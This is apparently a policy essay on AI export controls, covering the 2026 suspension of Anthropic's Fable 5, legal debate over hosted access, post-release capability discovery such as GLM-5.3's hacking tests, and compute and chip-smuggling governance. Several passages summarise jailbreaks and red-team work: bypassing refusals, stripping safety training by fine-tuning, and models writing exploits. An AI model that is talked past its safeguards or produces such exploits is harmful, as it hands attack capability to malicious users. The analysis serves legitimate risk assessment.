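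Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, prompted the order. David Sacks, by then the former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the order lifted, but if its results are right, the order took very little away from attackers.

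How much this matters depends on the purpose of the control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two policies. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if the model adds substantially to what an adversary could already do, which people in this debate call marginal risk. Under the second, it restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks the second policy is more defensible than its critics admit, because waiting for proof may mean acting too late. That is a good argument for restricting weights, which nobody can take back once others have them. It is weaker for a hosted model, because the host can still withdraw access once there is proof.

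Officials may also have had China in mind. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that they worried about a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. According to Hoefer, a similar report that a group linked to China had used Mythos rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

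On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In exchange, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models. Anthropic also promised officials early access to significant new models and computing power for their research.

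Legion, a customer that makes legal software in San Jose and employed developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped the case after the government lifted the order. The judge therefore never had to decide whether the order was lawful.

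### Is answering a question an export?

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that access to the model probably isn't an export. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or having a theoretical chance to get at the technology inside it, isn't necessarily a release. If access isn't an export, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign users in the United States. The essay makes an exception for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because they do receive the technology.

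For users abroad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sent something controlled out of the country. BIS's own guidance on cloud computing makes that harder. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as advising that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

Commerce could reply that giving users access to a model amounts to releasing it, because distillation lets them extract much of its ability from its answers. Anthropic's complaints about Chinese companies would be useful evidence for the government. Harvard Law Review answers with the example of compiled code, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to something like the source code. The possibility of extraction alone therefore shouldn't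 turn access into a release.

That comparison helps Anthropic less than it seems to, because BIS wrote an express exception for compiled code but has written none for hosted models. The scale of distillation is a better answer, since even the smallest campaign Anthropic described took 150,000 exchanges. A Canadian developer testing legal software collects nothing comparable, so the risk of distillation might justify requiring a licence for bulk use, but hardly for all use by foreigners.

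In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless makes a broader case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading AI model is just the sort of capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason to think the government can control weights, but it doesn't establish that using a model transfers them.

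Lutnick's choice of legal authority was also a problem. He justified a licence requirement that covered Canadians by citing a regulation about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits better but still applies to exports.

Harvard Law Review makes a weak argument that Anthropic might have claimed the exemption for published software because so many people were using its models. Anthropic had published neither the weights nor the code, and a company can't easily argue both that hosted use reveals too little to count as a release and that it reveals enough to count as publication.

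### When the answer is the controlled item

Rozenshtein suggests an argument that avoids the dispute about release. A model's answer might itself be "technology" if it contains information needed to develop or use controlled cyberattack tools, and a host clearly releases its answers to users. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models and did not name any class of answers. Rozenshtein also thinks a ban on all foreign use would need evidence that Anthropic's filters don't work.

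There is stronger support for the idea that a model's answers can be exports. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the export-control definitions depend on what information is for, not on who or what wrote it, so a missile guidance design is controlled whether it comes from an engineer or a chatbot. The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert who had classified military items for the State Department to put straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, to public models from four American developers. Every model produced information that the arms-export rules probably control, for at least one category of weapon.

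The institute presented this as a proof of concept. Nobody built a way to check whether the answers were right. The institute also kept the categories secret, so others can't easily repeat the test.

Just Security argues that the exporter in such a case is the company that hosts the model, because it decides who gets access. Civil penalties don't depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Training on public sources doesn't necessarily make an answer exempt. The model may combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and a private reply to one person isn't publication.

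To comply, the company would need to know who is asking and from where, and users can lie about both. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Blocking every controlled subject would remove much of aerospace, manufacturing and computing from the model, but answering everything might break the law. Just Security recommends concentrating on the most sensitive subjects and accepting some failures elsewhere. This seems to be the only workable approach.

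Someone who runs downloaded weights gets the same information from their own computer. Nobody sends the answer across a border, so there may be no exporter to hold responsible.

### Rules on remote access since June

In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to one kind of remote use, but only of chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires companies to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if the data centre takes on such customers later. BIS (2026) presents the measure as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting chips in a third country.

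WilmerHale calls this a significant exception to the older guidance that computing capacity isn't an export. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the bureau's authority to remote access. The House passed the bill in January, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. BIS's support for the bill suggests that officials doubted whether existing law was enough, which also weakens the legal case for the June order.

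No comparable rule covers the use of hosted models. BIS has removed the entry for weights from its list, and no court has ruled on whether BIS could send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

### Who holds the switch

The June order took effect within hours, without anyone tracking a physical object, because one company controlled every running copy. During the encryption dispute, by contrast, officials could refuse an export licence but couldn't stop anyone from running a program they already had. Critics at the R Street Institute argue that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, meaning necessary and scarce inputs that officials can track. Their argument is persuasive for published weights, but less so when one company controls every copy.

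Hosted access gives much less control over who the users are. Resellers have opened thousands of accounts under false identities, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. Screening and filters can deter amateurs and slow careful attackers, but a foreign intelligence agency can probably get access through a front company. The host can close an account when it discovers the deception, but it can't retrieve the answers it has already given. The protection lasts only until somebody publishes a model of similar ability, which has recently taken months.

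Any control over how the model is used belongs first to the company that holds the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that policies aimed at use turn companies into gatekeepers, which have to monitor customers, judge their intentions and intervene while also competing for their business. A publisher of weights does not have this role and does not learn through it how people are using the model.

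The state can direct the company that controls access to a model, sometimes without a formal order. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected that this shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

A government can easily use such power selectively. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but outsiders can't rule that out because the letter gave no explanation. Dario Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to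 block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging such risks and the lack of remedies milder than a shutdown.

The order also harmed people it was supposed to protect. Cyber defenders lost their best tools without warning, according to CEPA, a policy institute. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight, and competitors soon reminded them of it. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. These companies were selling something, so their statements are poor evidence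 of how many customers left. But their reasoning is sound, and it resembles Iran's case for making its own fuel. A hospital in Europe that can't risk another shutdown has good reason to download an open-weight model, even if nobody can withdraw it later.

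## Dangers discovered after release

The ability to withdraw a model matters most when somebody learns something alarming about it after people have started using it. Bomb designs rarely raised this concern. The physicists at Los Alamos weren't sure how powerful the explosion would be, but they knew they were designing a weapon, so Congress could later make the whole subject secret. The programmers who wrote DeCSS also knew what it was for.

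AI developers know much less in advance about what they are making than the people who produced earlier kinds of restricted information. They train a model to predict text and complete tasks, then test it to find out what it can do. A model that learns to write software tends to gain some ability to exploit flaws in it, even if the developer didn't want that. A government that wants to restrict dangerous models therefore has to rely on test results, and a model that seemed safe at release may no longer seem safe a year later.

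### Four sources of later danger

| Source of later danger | What is new after release | Can the developer test for it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered abilities | Only what people know about the model | Yes, with enough skill and enough attempts |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Partly, by trying the fine-tuning first |
| New tools and software | What people connect the model to | Only with tools that already exist |
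| Changes in the world | Targets, defences and public information | Hardly at all |

According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results from hacking tests when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep had each evaluated the model by the following week. CAISI's own assessment came about three weeks after the release. Z.ai may have run such tests without publishing them, so this is evidence that the public learned of the model's hacking abilities late, but not necessarily that those abilities surprised Z.ai.

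Testers can also miss an ability because the model rarely displays it. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in every hundred attempts. A developer who tests it 12 times has an 11 per cent chance of seeing a success (1 − 0.99¹²), and will probably record that the model can't do the task. Somebody who tests it 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that their employer, OpenAI, released in August 2025. They estimated that it would solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking challenges if it could make 367 attempts at each. A well-funded group may be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws on its own machines, but an intruder who wants to go unnoticed on a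 live network probably would not risk it.

### What further training adds

Improving a finished model costs far less than training a new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that people apply after the initial training, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser or choosing the best of several solutions. It compares them by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation would have produced the same improvement. A technique has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's score by as much as training it with five times the computation would.

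Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. For Kimi K2, 1 per cent of the estimated pre-training cost would be between $36,000 and $170,000.

These figures are old and come from a review, not new experiments. A technique that helps with one task may do nothing for another. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, so outsiders probably gain less by applying them afterward.

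OpenAI tried to measure what outsiders could still gain from gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a rigorous assessment of an open release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they made a version that no longer refused dangerous requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking.

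The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, whose weights are private, only once and by a single point. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

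In hacking, further training on 264 practice challenges produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance. No version of the model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues mostly attribute these results to the model's general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches too soon. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals didn't help either.

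OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models, and released it. The company was judging its own product, although SecureBio, a non-profit, took part in some of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better data, more elaborate software or extra pre-training might have brought out more ability. But they didn't give the competing open models the same further training, so their comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

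GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 suggests that further training can increase a model's hacking ability much more than OpenAI found. Z.ai built both models on the same 700-billion-weight base model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so a bigger base model can't explain the improvement. Anthropic later gave both models 100 tasks that required taking full control of a running program. GLM-5.2 failed all of them and GLM-5.3 succeeded at four, Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

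Z.ai has far more money and skill than most criminals. But GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-funded group could in principle have trained them further too. OpenAI's reassuring result on hacking is therefore best read as a finding about one 2025 model that had already received extensive general training.

### New tools and new targets

Better software can make the same weights more capable. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that models without special training in hacking could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers once they had a new toolkit. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave gpt-oss only basic tools. The two studies used different models and networks, so a toolkit might not have changed OpenAI's result. But a model's failure with simple tools is weak evidence that it would fail with better ones.

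Sometimes an unchanged model becomes more useful to an attacker because of what other people publish. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser and another known flaw. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working exploit. This took the model eight hours, required 20 minutes of a person's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Developers can't test a model before release on flaws that are reported later.

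### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking before it published the model's weights. On 14 August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. The danger was therefore only partly discovered after the release, when outsiders learned how close the model came to one that Anthropic had restricted and how easily people could get past its safeguards.

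Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues explain that the company had limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because it expected other developers to build similar models. The defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues argue that such models now exist.

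In one test, which used flaws in the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. For tasks that required full control of a program, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports success rates of 6 per cent for Mythos, 4 per cent for GLM-5.3, and zero for two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them so that a malicious web page could read files on a visitor's computer.

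The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could be due to chance, so the two models may be equally good at these tasks. Four successes in a hundred are also weak evidence of a large improvement over models that had none. But the evidence for GLM-5.3's ability doesn't come only from Anthropic. CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, ranked it first among open models at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues note. Epoch AI's experiments with Firefox in October also suggest that it is good at hacking.

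Anthropic's evidence about safeguards is harder to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware, the unmodified GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. But simple techniques got past its refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. When Anthropic altered the weights, GLM-5.3 refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests. Other downloadable models, including gpt-oss, have the same weakness.

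Anthropic compared a downloaded model on its own computers with a service that it protects with classifiers. Z.ai also has systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but the journalists Baptista and Chen report that critics think such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download the model. The results are therefore better evidence about the difference between downloaded and hosted models than about how careful Z.ai was. Claude's safeguards can also be bypassed, as researchers at Amazon had shown with Fable 5 in June.

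Anthropic has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering a stock market listing. The article adds that Anthropic released two new models only days after raising alarms about the speed of AI development. Tom's Hardware also calls the discovery about safeguards "less surprising", because altered open models are already easy to find, and says that running one at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. That is true for an individual at home, but GLM-5.3 has only a quarter as many weights as Kimi K3, which Hyperstack ran on chips that rent for $64 an hour, and the Flash version is smaller still.

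Anthropic's opponents also have interests in this dispute. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants more open American models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. The article also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. Evidence about exploits doesn't refute that argument, because a dangerous model may still be worth releasing widely.

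Z.ai argues more narrowly that small security teams and developers of open-source software need advanced defensive tools as much as large companies do. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models. This reduces the marginal risk from experts more than the marginal risk from people who couldn't have found the flaws themselves.

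### Publish now or host first?

A developer who is unsure whether a model is dangerous can offer hosted access first and decide later whether to publish the weights. A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose there are two periods, and a model with published weights brings society a benefit of b in each. Only hosting the model brings a smaller benefit, kb, because users can't modify it or run it privately. There is a probability p that the model has a dangerous ability, which would cause harm D if the weights were public.

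Assume that a period of hosting would reveal the danger before it did any harm. The developer would then withdraw the model, or publish the weights for the second period if no danger had appeared. The expected results are:

- publishing at once: 2b − pD
- hosting first: kb + (1 − p)b

Hosting first is better when its result is larger, which rearranges to

pD > b(1 − k + p)

The left side is the expected harm that waiting prevents. The right side is the benefit lost by waiting, which is b(1 − k) in the first period, because hosting is less useful, and pb in the second, because the developer may have to withdraw the model.

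If b is 10, k is 0.8 and p is 0.1, the loss from waiting is 10 × 0.3 = 3. The expected harm from publishing at once is 0.1 × D, so hosting first is better if D is more than 30, or three times the benefit of one period's open use. A developer that counted all the benefit but only a tenth of the harm would publish at once unless D was more than 300, which is a reason not to leave the decision to developers.

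Withdrawing a dangerous model prevents less harm if somebody else is about to publish an equivalent. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, waiting prevents only half the expected harm, so D must exceed 60 to justify waiting. This figure includes the harm from the other model but not its benefits. If the other model also gave users the benefits they lost through the withdrawal, the threshold would be 50.

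An equivalent model is more likely to appear over a longer period. When Kimi K3 came out in July, CAISI found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so withholding GLM-5.2 would have kept that level of ability from the public for only a few weeks. GLM-5.3 might have been harder to replace, since Kimi K3 failed all of Anthropic's tasks that required taking full control of a program.

The chance of an equivalent model can also mislead people when each developer considers only its own release. Suppose ten developers each publish a model in turn, and each model scores 3 points higher than the last on some dangerous skill. Each developer can truthfully say it added little, but the tenth model scores 30 points higher than the one they started from. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

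The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that hosting always reveals the danger in time. Hosting gives people a chance to notice undiscovered abilities, but the developer may not think of every way to fine-tune the model, and nobody can try tools that don't exist yet. If hosting reveals only a quarter of dangers, and no equivalent model is coming, D must exceed 90 for waiting to be worthwhile. Waiting is still justified for severe dangers, but they must be much larger than if hosting always revealed them.

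Z.ai's two-week delay was a short version of hosting a model before releasing its weights. Selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also let the public use the Flash version under the name Ox Alpha before it published the weights. But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared about a month after Z.ai announced the delay, when the weights were already public. Z.ai had also announced when the delay would end, and waiting prevents harm only if the developer is willing to keep the weights private when the tests go badly.

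### Earlier technologies that surprised people

Before model weights, other things had also proved dangerous after publication. Virologists published the genome of the polio virus in 1981, when nobody could build a virus from a sequence. By 2002 the tools had improved, and American researchers built the virus from the published sequence, using DNA they had ordered by post. The engineers who built the early Internet also learned about some of its weaknesses late. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread from machine to machine and disabled thousands of them.

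Weights therefore differ from bomb designs and ciphers in that their dangers may be discovered after release, but genomes and computer networks share this trait. Someone who cites published biology as a precedent could reasonably say that science lived with this risk for decades. However, an AI company can let people look for problems in a model while keeping the weights on its own servers, and virologists had no equivalent for the polio genome. The developer of an open model also can't repair copies that belong to other people, whereas the owners of machines on the early Internet could at least repair their own.

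Another objection is that a published model becomes less dangerous with time. Its weights stay the same while defences improve, and once users install fixes for the flaws Mythos Preview found, GLM-5.3 can't exploit those flaws. Criminals will also prefer newer models when they can get them, so an old one matters less each year. This argument is good for a model that people leave unchanged, but weaker if they keep training it and connecting it to better tools. An old model can also exploit newly fixed flaws on computers that haven't been updated.

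Supporters of open models also argue that publishing a model helps people find its dangers sooner, because more people can look for them. The quick tests of GLM-5.2 support this. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to a model's weights. Anthropic was able to alter GLM-5.3 and measure the effect only because Z.ai had published the weights, and outsiders can't do the same to Claude without Anthropic's permission.

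But finding a danger early helps less when nobody can withdraw the model. Warnings still help defenders prepare, and other developers can learn from them before releasing their own models. A developer might get much of the benefit by first giving the weights to selected researchers, though the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did.

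## Training compute as a point of control

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a government that wants to control a dangerous model has to act before publication. It could act as early as training, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Ideas offer no similar point of control. James Ellis thought of public-key encryption in bed, and the programmers who turned such ideas into software needed only ordinary computers.

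The physical bottleneck of training compute distinguishes AI model weights from ideas, ciphers and exploits, but not from nuclear weapons, which governments have controlled mainly through uranium and plutonium. Pathogens fall in between, since someone with a genome sequence usually has to buy synthetic DNA from a company, which can check the order.

### Four properties of computing hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, is probably the fullest case for governing AI through hardware. They argue that four properties make computing hardware easier to control than anything else that goes into a model.

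Large amounts of training compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The building that houses it can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a large power connection. Satellites can photograph the building unless it is underground, but a photograph doesn't show what the computers inside are calculating.

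Hardware is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two laboratories can use the same published algorithm at once, but they cannot both use the same hour of a chip's time. An owner who finds an intruder using the chips can cut off the intruder's access, but a developer cannot do this to someone who has stolen its weights.

Officials can quantify training compute by counting chips and looking up how fast each one works. This gives an upper limit on how much training the chips' owner can do in a year. Nobody can measure a research team's talent this way.

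Finally, the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced chips to other firms' designs. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. By contrast, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, tries to control.

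Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to training, and the model that results, on all four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

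These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The last row fits a private model much better than a published one. After publication, anyone with a copy can supply the model to others, so the developer can't exclude anyone and the supply is no longer concentrated.

### What 10²⁶ operations require

Regulators usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, C, which the following rule estimates:

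C = 6ND

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The earlier estimate for Kimi K2's pre-training used the same rule.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. His later export control on closed weights used the same threshold and counted any fine-tuning towards it, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, as Gomes notes.

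To find how many chips a run needs, divide C by the useful operations that one chip performs during the run. An H100 might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. So a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

The chips would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling. Renting them at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour would cost $104 million to $208 million. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put the cost at $100 million or more, but the prices in their footnote imply about $520 million. Their $100 million figure matches a training run one-fifth as large, which is the size they give for GPT-4.

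| Training run | Operations | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | 29 |
| Kimi K2's pre-training | 3 × 10²⁴ | 870 |
| Kimi K3's pre-training, if it used as many tokens as K2's | About 10²⁵ | 2,800 |
| Biden's general threshold | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |

Only the 104 billion weights that Kimi K3 uses for each token count towards N, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used, and post-training adds to the total compute. Still, a threshold set for the largest American models probably misses open-weight models that are only months behind them.

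Small specialised models are even harder to control through training compute. AlphaFold 2, the program for predicting protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A university laboratory could get the 29 chips needed to train such a model, so a rule aimed at models of this size would have to cover many more people. Changing a finished model can take even less compute. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2.

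Biden's order also covered hardware, but only clusters in a single data centre with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second. That is the capacity of about 100,000 H100s at their standard peak speed. A developer could therefore have operated a cluster of 29,000 chips without reporting it, even when using it for a training run that had to be reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

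### Chips and enriched uranium

Hatz recounts that proposals in the 1940s would have controlled nuclear weapons by putting fissionable raw materials under an international organisation. Those proposals failed, but governments later built a system that consists largely of bookkeeping. States record who produces nuclear material, where it goes and how it is disposed of, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the records against their own measurements.

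Inspectors pay particular attention to enrichment. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Analysts use a country's stock of uranium and its number of centrifuges to estimate its "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough for one bomb.

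Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both have a physical input that governments can monitor. A chip is more like the centrifuge than the uranium, because it processes the data. One could also calculate a breakout time for training. An organisation with 2,900 H100s, for example, would need about 1,000 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

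Chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't look for them with radiation detectors. Their past use is also harder to check. Inspectors can test dust from an enrichment plant to learn how far its operators enriched the uranium, but a chip keeps no trace of a training run once its owner has cleared the memory.

AI has mostly civilian uses. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, which AI lacks. The United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, under which partners can run power stations but agree not to enrich uranium. No similar agreement would let a company train a model for drug research but not for making poisons.

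Klyman and Piliero overstate how clearly civilian and military nuclear technology can be separated. They describe reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium as unique to bomb-making, but France does it to make fuel for power stations. Iran's enrichment programme also caused decades of dispute because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Still, an inspector can measure whether uranium is 4 or 90 per cent enriched, and nobody can make an equivalent measurement of a chip.

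Controls on AI chips have one advantage over controls on uranium, because chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, while uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years. A country that smuggles in a large stock of chips has to keep smuggling newer ones to compete with developers who buy the latest.

Inspectors limit the number of bombs by accounting for uranium and plutonium. Accounting for chips could limit how many organisations can train a leading model, but not how many use a copy of its weights. Because of this difference, the most important between the two, the comparison with uranium supports controlling who can create a model, but not the hope of containing it afterwards.

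### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

The United States imposed broad restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended them to chips designed to fall just below the first limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Chinese organisations have continued to get restricted chips.

GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports about six American prosecutions for smuggling. In one, a ring in Texas allegedly replaced the labels on $160 million worth of chips. In another, employees of the server maker Super Micro allegedly sent $510 million worth of servers to China, used dummy servers to fool inspectors and removed serial numbers with a hairdryer. In August 2026 Taiwan charged several people with smuggling 74 of the largest servers, which Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had insisted were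 too big to smuggle. The accused allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers to move them.

Prosecutions cover only smugglers who get caught. Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, and that they might make up a third of the country's computing capacity. Both estimates come second-hand from a blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026).

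The US government has also licensed sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Reuters dates the licences to the six months from December 2025.

| Source of chips | Approximate number | Clusters of 29,000 it could fill |
|---|---|---|
| The Taiwan case, if each server held eight chips | 600 | 0.02 |
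| The Texas case, at $30,000 per chip | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| All smuggling up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 10 to 55 |
| Licences from December 2025 to May 2026 | 880,000 | 30 |

The table counts all the chips as H100s, although some are faster, and a licence doesn't prove that the buyer received the chips. But if these figures are roughly right, China could have enough hardware for many runs of 10²⁶ operations, and the United States would have allowed the sale of much of it.

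Chinese companies also rent data-centre capacity abroad, including about 65 per cent of the capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers until November 2026, when the Trump administration replaced Biden's unenforced licensing rule, according to Reuters. The new rule requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

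This history gives little support to the claim that chips are quantifiable. The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, whereas nuclear inspectors aim to detect the loss of enough material for a single bomb. The choice of inspectors partly explains the uncertainty. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person inspections, but GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell, often carry them out. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

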